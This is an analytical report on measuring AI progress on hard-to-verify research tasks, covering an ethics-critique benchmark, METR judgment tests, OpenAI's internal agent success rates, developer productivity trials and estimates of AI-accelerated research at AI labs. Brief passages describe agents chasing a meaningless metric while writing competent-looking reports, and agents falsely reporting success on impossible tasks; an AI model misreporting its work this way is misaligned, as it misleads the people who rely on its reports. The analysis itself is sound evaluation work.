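One argument in the collection is meant to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One plausible-sounding critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, rated its strength at 0.9 and its correctness at 1. A better critique, which the experts rated between 0.95 and 1, is that the moral claim is hidden in the second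 premise, because if all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do.

The collection asks models to rate critiques of positions in ethics rather than decide which positions are right. Experts who disagree about whether a moral theory is true can often agree on whether an objection to it is good. Epoch AI describes a version with 1,461 critiques of 560 positions and 2,140 expert ratings. A model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The creators estimate that the highest achievable score is about 85, because experts don't fully agree with one another. This estimate is based on around 50 critiques that four to six people rated independently.

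The scores have some weaknesses as a measure of judgment. Emery Cooper had rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the version that Cooper and colleagues described, and the next most active rater had rated 211, so a high score partly means agreeing with one philosopher. AI-written critiques in the collection also tend to be weak, while the long ones that the researchers wrote are nearly always strong, so a model could do quite well by recognising who wrote each critique.

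### Choosing what to work on

METR also saw problems with judgment in longer research tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model completed some that no public model had completed in METR's earlier tests. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. It also sometimes misread subtle instructions in the software tasks. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

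Without tests to expose such mistakes, an agent can spend a whole research project improving a number that doesn't matter, and its report may still look competent.

METR's tests before later releases included more work of this kind. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used LMCA and Sunlight, a task in which the agent does open-ended research and writes a report. In November, METR (2026) called the newly released Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks". METR's main evidence was information from Anthropic and a strong result on a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. A program can time that contest, so the result provides little evidence about whether judgment improved as much.

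### Research ideas before and after the experiment

All these tests ask experts to grade work soon after they see it. Two studies of research ideas show how much such grades can differ from the eventual result. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto asked specialists in language technology to write research proposals, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate others on the same topics. Other specialists reviewed all the proposals without knowing who or what had written each one. The AI proposals averaged 5.64 for novelty on a ten-point scale, and the human ones averaged 4.84.

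In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers then tested whether the ideas worked. They recruited 43 experts and randomly assigned each an idea from either a person or the AI. Each expert spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a four-page paper. Specialists again reviewed the results blind.

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure: novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost their earlier lead, and the human ideas scored higher on average on many measures. With only 43 projects, the final ranking is uncertain, but the larger fall for AI ideas is well supported. The model was from 2024, so the result can't show how good later models' ideas are.

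The fall shows a risk in using quick expert ratings as rewards. Developers who trained a model on the first set of reviews would have rewarded ideas that sounded novel, some of which would have failed when tried. Rewarding the ideas that worked would have taken 100 hours of expert labour for each one. AI agents might do that work much more cheaply, at least when the experiment consists only of running code. Better performance on checkable tasks could then help with judgment indirectly, by letting developers find out sooner which ideas were good.

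Agents couldn't speed up everything in this way. A new method for translating text can fail within days, but a research programme may take years to prove worthwhile, and an idea that looks useless now may matter later.

### Why there is no trend line for judgment

METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, partly because there are few such tasks and progress is hard to detect when the success rate is near zero. The table illustrates this with a hypothetical case in which METR's staff review 20 AI-designed evaluations from each generation of models, and the models improve as fast as on the software benchmark. It starts from a success rate of 0.1% and uses the earlier slope of 0.6 logits per doubling, with a doubling every 3.6 months.

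| Months from the start | True success rate | Chance that all 20 designs fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 98% |
| 14 | 1% | 82% |
| 24 | 5% | 36% |
| 28 | 10% | 12% |
| 36 | 30% | Under 0.1% |

The staff would probably see no useful designs for more than a year, and might still see none after two, even though the models were improving at full speed. METR's result is therefore compatible with rate transfer, but also with a plateau just above zero. The change from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is worth taking seriously because it reflects improvement that a count of useful designs would miss.

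The labels can't give a growth rate, though. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims such as "AI is improving exponentially" need a scale on which every unit is the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. He thinks no measure of AI capability has this property. METR's labels show which models did better, but the step from "clearly below" to "borderline" could be much easier or much harder than the next step, to designs that METR would use.

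Graders' ratings are also noisy. In LMCA, four people rated the strength of one critique of a voting system from 0.55 to 0.94, although their overall ratings were close, between 0.27 and 0.35. Averaging over many critiques removes much of this noise. With 1,461 critiques, chance would typically move a model's score by only about 2 points. A handful of evaluation designs provides far fewer items to average over, and each takes an expert longer to assess.

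There is no agreed way to measure how long these tasks are, so adding more tasks and graders would not be enough to produce a time horizon. An expert philosopher can rate a short critique in about ten minutes but may have needed years of study to do it well, and a beginner could spend a week on it and still get it wrong. A researcher might think of a good evaluation in a moment or after six months of failed attempts. Even for METR's newer tasks in general, Faisal reports that most of the human times are estimates.

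METR could also measure the rate of progress by showing graders pairs of designs from different models and asking which is better. If a new model's designs beat last year's 73% of the time, the new model is ahead by one logit. Repeating the comparison every year would give a trend in judgment without anyone having to time the work, and including designs by people would show how far the models still had to go. However, graders would still be judging designs by how good they look before anyone has used them.

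## Research tasks delegated to agents inside AI companies

METR designed its judgment tasks as tests. The everyday work that AI researchers give to agents is closer to what forecasters want to predict, because nobody picked it for being easy to score. OpenAI published success rates for such work in September and November 2026. Forecasters can use these figures to estimate a horizon ratio for real research tasks and check whether the ratio is growing.

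### How OpenAI counts a success

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the September report, used an AI classifier to look for evidence of whether coding agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI sorted the tasks into bands by an estimate of how long a person would have taken. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

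OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. These would have been nearly impossible to score, but excluding them reintroduces some of the selection bias found in benchmarks. The figures come from real work, but they favor tasks whose results appear quickly, such as repairing a broken script.

The November report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, compared March with October using an updated method. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed these shares of tasks without human intervention:

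| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeed much more often when someone helps. In the September data, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed over the previous six months needed at least one intervention. If that was also true in March under the newer method, agents with occasional help completed more than 26% of these tasks, at least twice the unaided rate. The unaided rate is the fairer comparison with METR's horizons, since METR's agents get no help.

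Success also varied widely by type of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. At the earlier slope of 0.6 logits per doubling, that difference implies a time horizon about 16 times longer for monitoring than for inference and serving code within the same company. Some of the difference may be due to task length, if monitoring tasks are shorter.

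Verifiability doesn't explain this difference well. A program can check whether serving code runs, how fast it is and whether its output is right, but it may take an expert to tell whether an odd curve in a training run is a real problem. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, described the weak spot as core software engineering, which is also where many of METR's tasks come from. Serving code may be hard for other reasons, such as having to fit into a large existing system.

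### Two horizons from the same figures

The two time bands are enough for a rough estimate of time horizons, which is this report's own calculation, not OpenAI's or METR's. It uses the geometric midpoint of each band as the typical task length, 2.83 hours for the shorter band and 5.66 hours for the longer one. The second length is twice the first, so the slope per doubling is the difference in log-odds between the bands.

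In October, success rates of 46% and 35% correspond to log-odds of −0.16 and −0.62, so the log-odds fall by 0.46 with each doubling of task length. A 50% success rate requires a task 0.35 doublings (0.16 / 0.46) shorter than 2.83 hours, so the 50% horizon is about 2.2 hours. An 80% success rate requires halving the task length about three more times (1.39 / 0.46), so the 80% horizon is 16 minutes.

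| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| Slope, in logits per doubling | 0.69 | 0.46 | |

The two horizons grew at such different rates because the line became flatter. Agents improved by 1.05 logits on the shorter tasks and 1.28 on the longer ones. On a flatter line, success rises more slowly as tasks get shorter, so tasks have to be even shorter before success reaches 80%.

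The best 50% horizon on METR's tasks was about 12 hours in March and about 40 hours in November, or 14 and 18 times OpenAI's 50% horizons. METR's error bars are far too wide to tell those ratios apart, so a forecaster who looks at 50% success could reasonably conclude that rate transfer roughly holds. At 80% success, the ratio rose from between 9 and 14 to between 24 and 37, assuming METR's 80% horizon is still four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon. On that assumption, a forecaster who looks at 80% success would see the gap more than double in about seven months.

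The 50% result doesn't fully support rate transfer either. Its doubling time is five months, compared with METR's 3.6, and if both trends continued for two years, the ratio would nearly quadruple, from 18 to about 66.

The 80% figures are much less reliable than the 50% ones because they lie far outside the two bands. In October, the 50% horizon was inside the shorter band, but the 80% horizon was more than three doublings below that band's midpoint, so a small error in either success rate changes it a lot. If the true October rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks was 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes. If it was 38%, the 80% horizon would be under 7 minutes, about half the March figure. The 50% horizon would stay between 2 and 2.4 hours in both cases.

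Success rates on short tasks would directly test whether a straight line through the two longer bands is the right way to find an 80% horizon. The October line predicts that agents succeed on about 77% of tasks that take a person 15 to 30 minutes, and the March line predicts about 70%. If agents completed 90% of these tasks in October, the straight line would be the wrong method.

Which success rate to use depends on what happens after a failure. At a 50% success rate, a researcher who checks every result can discard the failures and still save time. An agent that works through five steps in a row unchecked would finish the whole job 33% of the time at 80% success per step, and only 3% of the time at 50%. Forecasts of fully automated research therefore depend more on the higher success rates, where OpenAI's two bands are least informative.

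### Naam's case against the benchmark trend

The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, centred his argument on 80% success. He compared task horizons inside OpenAI and Google with two benchmark-based forecasts: the original *AI 2027* scenario and an estimate of METR's horizon from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

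| Source of the 80% horizon | Divided by OpenAI's internal horizon | Divided by Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| ECI estimate matched to the company's model | 33 | 41 |
| ECI estimate for the frontier on September 1 (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |

Dividing 26.7 hours by Naam's ratios gives an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 13 to 16 minutes from the two-band calculation.

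If the ratios stayed constant, they would mean fairly short delays. At 3.6 months per doubling, a ratio of 33 means a delay of 18 months, 41 means 19 months, and 177 means 27 months. Naam's more important claim is that the ratios are growing. He found that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied. If that continues, the delay will keep getting longer.

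He attributes the gap to the bias that mechanical scoring introduces into benchmarks. He doesn't blame METR, which he says understands the problem and is working on it, or the forecasters, who had no data from real work when they built their models.

Naam took his figures for Google from its documentation of the Gemini 4 Argon model. In its safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google found that some parts of AI research were becoming automated, but people remained involved and research as a whole had not sped up significantly. These findings are consistent with short internal time horizons, but also with longer ones if something other than agents' ability, such as limited computing power, was holding research back.

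### Three objections

In an addendum, Naam lists three objections from his critics: ECI may not be the right measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies he looked at, and some of the tasks may be impossible.

The objection to ECI matters most for Naam's larger ratios. METR's November estimate of about 40 hours at 50% success implies an 80% horizon of roughly 7 to 10 hours, if the 50% horizon is still four to six times the 80% horizon. That is well below the 26.7 hours that Naam's ECI method gives for September. Dividing 7 to 10 hours by OpenAI's 12 minutes gives a ratio of 33 to 50, so METR's own measurements support a ratio close to Naam's model-matched figure rather than 133.

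Any lead Anthropic has can't explain the ratio of 33 either, because that figure compares OpenAI's horizon with an estimate for OpenAI's model. It could explain some of the difference between 33 and 133. The performance of Anthropic's models might also drop less from the benchmark to real work, since their code was higher quality than GPT-5's in METR's maintainer study.

Anthropic has published a different measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the index weights tasks by human working time. Anthropic's measure is less affected by selective delegation than OpenAI's rate because it covers all the work, including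 what people kept for themselves, rather than only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. However, it rises when staff hand over more work, even if Claude gets no better at it. It also relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

So the 26% can't be converted into a horizon or compared with OpenAI's 46%. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's, and that it made METR redact the most compelling evidence from an assessment of its research. Without that data, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's horizon ratio is smaller.

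### When some tasks can't be done

The third objection, that some delegated tasks are impossible, could change the result a great deal. Someone had shown that a person could do most of METR's original tasks, but researchers have no such guarantee when they delegate. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a training method that can't work, or to analyse data that the agent has no permission to open. Neither a more capable agent nor a person would succeed at these tasks.

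If 25% of tasks are impossible, no agent can succeed on more than 75%, and a curve that ignores this limit will give a misleadingly short 80% horizon. The next table repeats the two-band calculation for possible tasks only, assuming the impossible share was the same in both bands and both months.

| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon, March to October | Doubling time | 80% horizon, March to October | Doubling time |
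|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 to 2.2 hours | 5.0 months | 13 to 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 15% | 1.1 to 3.5 hours | 4.1 months | 17 to 34 minutes | 7 months |
| 25% | 1.3 to 4.8 hours | 3.7 months | 22 to 58 minutes | 5 months |

If a quarter of the tasks were impossible, the 50% horizon would have doubled about as fast as METR's, and most of the stagnation in the 80% horizon would disappear. The real share is unknown. It can't be above 21% for monitoring, where agents succeeded 79% of the time, but it could be higher for other kinds of work. OpenAI could estimate it by asking experienced researchers to attempt a random sample of the tasks that agents failed.

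Removing impossible tasks makes the comparison with METR fairer, but these tasks still matter to employers. An agent that recognises a hopeless request within ten minutes and explains why is far more useful than one that works on it all day and reports success. A pass-or-fail rate may not distinguish the two agents.

### Whose hours

METR measures tasks by how long they take skilled newcomers, but OpenAI may measure them by how long they take researchers who already know the code. If so, and if newcomers would take 5 to 18 times as long, as METR's contractors did, OpenAI's 50% horizon of 2.2 hours would be 11 to 40 hours on METR's scale. METR's own 50% horizon is 40 hours, so the difference in whose time is measured could explain much or all of the gap between the two horizons.

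That range is very rough, but a forecaster who converts a benchmark horizon into a date for real research has to know which kind of person the hours refer to. The choice of person affects the level more than the rate of growth, as long as OpenAI estimated the hours the same way in March and October.

Random errors in the estimates can put tasks in the wrong band, which brings the two bands' success rates closer together and flattens the line. If a fifth of the tasks in each band really belonged in the other, correcting this would raise the 80% horizon from 13 minutes to 42 in March and from 16 minutes to 48 in October. Both horizons would roughly triple, but the growth between them would still be small. Such errors could therefore explain why internal 80% horizons are so short, but not why they grew so slowly, unless the errors became more common between March and October.

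### What researchers choose to delegate

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents over the year, so better agents may not account for all of the rise from 23% to 46%.

Researchers presumably don't delegate tasks they expect an agent to fail, so the published rates probably overstate how well agents would do on all research tasks of the same length. Suppose researchers delegate half of their two-to-four-hour tasks. If agents succeed on 46% of that half and nothing is known about the rest, their success rate on all such tasks could be anywhere from 23% to 73%. If agents would do no better on the tasks researchers kept, the overall rate would be at most 46%.

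As agents improve, researchers also give them harder work, which makes progress look slower than it is. OpenAI's September data and its staff's impressions both suggested that longer and higher-level tasks were becoming more common. Suppose, for example, that two-thirds of October's two-to-four-hour tasks were of the kinds that researchers delegated in March and the rest were harder, and that agents succeeded on 58% of the familiar kinds and 22% of the harder ones. The overall success rate would be the published 46%, but success on the familiar kinds would have risen from 23% to 58%. Measured in logits, that is nearly one and a half times the published improvement from 23% to 46%.

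The mix of delegated tasks can also shift towards easier work. Between January and August, OpenAI saw especially notable increases in the use of agents for technical help and for monitoring runs, and agents later had a 79% success rate on monitoring. As an extreme example, suppose researchers delegated only monitoring and serving code, with success rates fixed at 79% and 25%. If monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of tasks, overall success would rise from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents.

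These two shifts push the trend in opposite directions, and the published rates don't show which was larger. Reweighting each month's results to a fixed mix of work, as in Pearl and Bareinboim's transport formula, would remove the second distortion. It would remove the first only if OpenAI could also classify tasks by difficulty within each type of work. A more convincing test would be to give October's agents a random sample of March's tasks, saved with the code as it stood at the time. The tasks would then be identical, although a newer model might have seen some of the solutions in training.

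A few heavy users may also have a large influence on the results. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Some models cost much more than others, so higher spending doesn't necessarily mean more tasks. But if heavy users do delegate more tasks, an average over tasks mostly reflects their habits, and they may be better than their colleagues at choosing and describing the work. Giving each researcher equal weight would show whether heavy users are skewing the average.

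The largest omission is high-level planning, the work that forecasters find hardest to predict. In the September data, it was still a minimal fraction of the text that agents produced. Text is an imperfect measure, since a decision takes fewer words than a program, but the small share suggests that researchers were mostly delegating other work. A horizon ratio of 18 or 33 for delegated tasks is therefore a poor guide to how well agents would set a research agenda. If agents are weakest at judgment, the ratio for that work would be larger.

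OpenAI's interviews for the November report are consistent with this, but they also show signs of change. According to The Rundown AI, researchers still criticised agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They said people had come up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to generate key insights for the pretraining of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over agents in ideas.

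## Output and productivity where agents are used

OpenAI's agents finished 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them in October 2026, but that figure doesn't measure how much more research the company got done. Researchers also have to choose tasks, describe them, check the results and fix the failures, and an experiment ready to run may still have to wait for computing power. Output can therefore rise much less than the agents' success rate. It can also rise when agents rarely succeed alone, if people can fix a failed attempt faster than they could do the task themselves.

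### How the slow steps limit the whole

Suppose a team spends 60% of its time on work that a program can check, such as writing code and fixing failed tests, and 40% on deciding what to build and judging whether the result is any good. Agents make the first part s times faster, and the second part takes as long as before. Then

overall speed-up = 1 / (0.4 + 0.6/s)

If s is 10, the checkable work shrinks from 60% of the old total time to 6%. The other 40% is unchanged, so the whole job takes 46% of the time it used to, and the team is about 2.2 times faster.

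| Speed-up on the checkable part | Speed-up of the whole job |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.43 times |
| 10 times | 2.17 times |
| 100 times | 2.46 times |
| Unlimited | 2.50 times |

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Kwa's model of automated AI research uses the version in the last row. Once the checkable part is ten times faster, making it a hundred times faster raises the overall speed by only 13%, while making the other part one and a half times faster would raise it by about 40%. Checking the agents' work can also reduce the gain. If checking takes an hour for every ten hours the job used to take, the speed-up falls from 2.2 to 1.8.

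The formula assumes that the team keeps working the same way. A team that can run experiments with little effort may test all five of its ideas instead of arguing about which is best, which replaces some judgment with checkable work. The limit of 2.5 would then be too low.

### METR's trials with experienced developers

In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, most of which they expected to finish in an hour or two, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to make them faster, and *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) points out that they thought it was speeding them up while it was slowing them down.

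This slowdown does not clearly conflict with the time-horizon trend. The best models of early 2025 had horizons of under two hours. METR bases task lengths on how long they take people new to a project, so a task that takes one of these developers an hour could count as a much longer one.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown. But METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because the trial was missing the people and tasks that benefited most from AI. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common.

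Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in 2. Suppose a developer submits ten two-hour tasks, on which AI saves 4% of the time, and holds back one such 20-hour task. The trial would measure a 4% saving, but across all eleven tasks AI would cut the time from 40 hours to about 21, a saving of 47%.

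A reanalysis of the data gives some support to METR's explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speed-up overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers could apparently predict to some extent where AI would help, so the tasks they withheld probably had larger gains too.

Timing the work had also become harder, because some developers did something else while an agent worked on a task and found it difficult to say how long that task had taken them. A person who supervises four agents at once may finish more work in a day even if each task takes longer than it would by hand.

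In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but said it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The difference would make sense if people use AI for extra work they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth doing. METR's own staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

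### A company that doubled its pull requests

Field data avoid some of these problems because nobody has to give up AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. Ten months later, the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

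AI may not have caused all of this increase. He and colleagues compared developers who used AI with coworkers who didn't in the same month, and attributed a 1.46-fold increase to AI. Only about 12% came when a developer first started using it, and the rest built up with use. The comparison leaves out anything that affected all developers at once, including AI tools that reviewed the whole company's code, so the researchers could only place AI's effect between about 1.5-fold and 2.1-fold.

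The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a target for pull requests gives developers a reason to split their work into smaller ones. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But some faults take longer to appear, and developers may never reverse code that is merely hard to maintain.

Review became the slow step. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

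| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The company kept up partly by having people look at less of the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar but weaker pattern in open-source AI projects, where people typically reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, by about 8 percentage points. That gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a small number of prolific contributors probably explain it.

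This makes the doubling hard for a forecaster to interpret. The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the agents' code that passed the tests. A company that stops having people decide whether code is acceptable will merge more of it, whether or not agents have become better at meeting the maintainers' standard.

The gain also depended on the age of the project. AI increased output by 44% in projects the company had started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain could be due to chance. The company had unlimited tool budgets and many new projects, which He and colleagues consider close to an ideal setting for AI, so they treat their estimates as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

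He et al. found no clear increase in AI users' output advantage over their colleagues after the releases of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. If output closely followed benchmark scores, that advantage should have grown each time a much better model came out. But only 36 developers were working without AI after the last release, too few for a precise comparison, and developers may have taken months to change how they worked.

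### From code to software that people use

A pull request is still only part of a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked work from the first lines of code to the finished release for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.

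| Measure | Level after adopting all three kinds of AI tool, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Three kinds of AI coding tools together raised commits by 180% but releases by only 30%: tools that complete a line as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task.

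Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a *weak-link* model, in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. How well one can replace the other depends on a number called the elasticity of substitution. At zero, extra code is useless without extra human effort in fixed proportion, and the higher the number, the more easily code can stand in for effort. The researchers estimated it at 0.25. If code and effort matter equally at one stage, and both start at 1, that gives

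output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. These figures use equal weights on code and effort for illustration, but the elasticity comes from the data, and it is low enough that human effort soon limits output.

Better tools still increased the number of releases. The first kind of tool alone raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%, and all three together raised them by 180% and 30%. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps are equal percentage changes, releases gained about three-tenths as much as commits with the first kind of tool and about a quarter as much with all three. The ratio is fairly stable, though two points are too few to show a trend. Neither commits nor releases measure the quality of the software.

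The last step is finding users. Demirer and colleagues counted new applications in four online marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new applications has risen since mid-2025, but their total use in the first three months hasn't increased in any of the four marketplaces. A growing share don't attract even a modest audience.

Many of the new applications may not be worth using, which would fit the idea that AI helps much more with building software than with deciding what to build. But good applications can also take time to become known, and people have limited time to use them. The researchers couldn't separate poor quality from slow discovery. Their data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use, which doesn't need to find customers.

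### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

AI companies can measure a more relevant output, which is how quickly their models improve. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

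| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training hadn't caused the acceleration that began in late 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more at the start.

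Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny lists details of bottlenecks among the missing evidence. Those details might have shown whether human judgment was holding research back. METR took no payment. One member of its team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

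Anthropic's researchers were still doing the hardest parts of the research themselves. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although staff described "signs of life". The company's pace could still double. In the earlier calculation, it would work about 2.2 times as fast if 60% of the research became ten times faster and people did the rest as before.

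Code output also grew much more than the pace of progress. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Anthropic's figure covers a different period from METR's, so the two aren't directly comparable, but the gap between eight and about two resembles the one Demirer and colleagues found between code and releases.

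Forecasters have drawn strong conclusions from METR's estimate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a level reached five months later in the *AI 2027* scenario. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The system would have to choose research directions as well as carry them out, but METR's estimate mostly covers tasks with clear answers.

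Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thought the doubling ruled out some economists' strongest claims about bottlenecks, because more research labour had sped up progress and a shortage of computing power had not prevented this. He still thought computing power could plausibly become a limit later. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But a smooth rise so far is weak evidence that the limit is far away. In the 60–40 example, a team that is already 2.2 times faster can't get beyond 2.5 times without speeding up the other 40% of the work.

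The choice of measure can also affect whether Anthropic appears to have crossed a threshold in its safety policy. The threshold is for when AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress, which requires overall capabilities to be improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. If abilities that are hard to test are improving more slowly, the rate of improvement on an index of benchmark scores could double before the rate for overall capabilities does.

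### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October 2026, by contrast, Google had found no significant speed-up in its research as a whole. But on November 29, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. He was referring to AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug the next models.

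Both statements could be true, because AI can contribute a lot to progress without making it faster than before if progress is also becoming harder. Suppose that without AI the pace of research would have fallen by a third, and that AI makes research one and a half times as fast. The pace would then be the same as before, and a comparison with the past would show no acceleration. METR's estimate for Anthropic is also a comparison with the past, so it could understate AI's contribution there.

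Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer work in mind, and he linked self-improvement to a faster launch schedule. A company can release models more often without making more progress per year, so launch frequency is a weaker measure of progress than capability scores. An outside assessment like the one METR did at Anthropic would help settle which account is more accurate.

### Working back from output to ability

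Even a perfect measurement of output would not be enough to determine what the agents could do. In each row of the next table, a team works exactly twice as fast as before. As in the earlier example, the team used to spend 60% of its time on checkable work and 40% on the rest.

| Checkable work | Hard-to-verify work | Whole job | Share of the team's time now spent on hard-to-verify work |
|---|---|---|---|
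| 6 times faster | No faster | 2 times faster | 80% |
| 2 times faster | 2 times faster | 2 times faster | 40% |
| 1.5 times faster | 4 times faster | 2 times faster | 20% |

Agents don't help with judgment in the first row, but in the last row they help with it more than with anything else. A doubling of output therefore doesn't prove that agents can do the part of the work that is hard to verify.

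Small productivity gains don't prove that agents' ability failed to carry over to open-ended work. Suppose agents could do every part of a job as well as people and in a tenth of the time, but the company required people to read everything the agents produced, which took 60% of the time the job used to take. The job would then take 70% of its original time, making the company only about 1.4 times as fast. A forecaster who saw that result might conclude that agents did badly on real work, when the cause was the company's checking rule. The rule might still be sensible if the company had no faster way to judge the agents' work.

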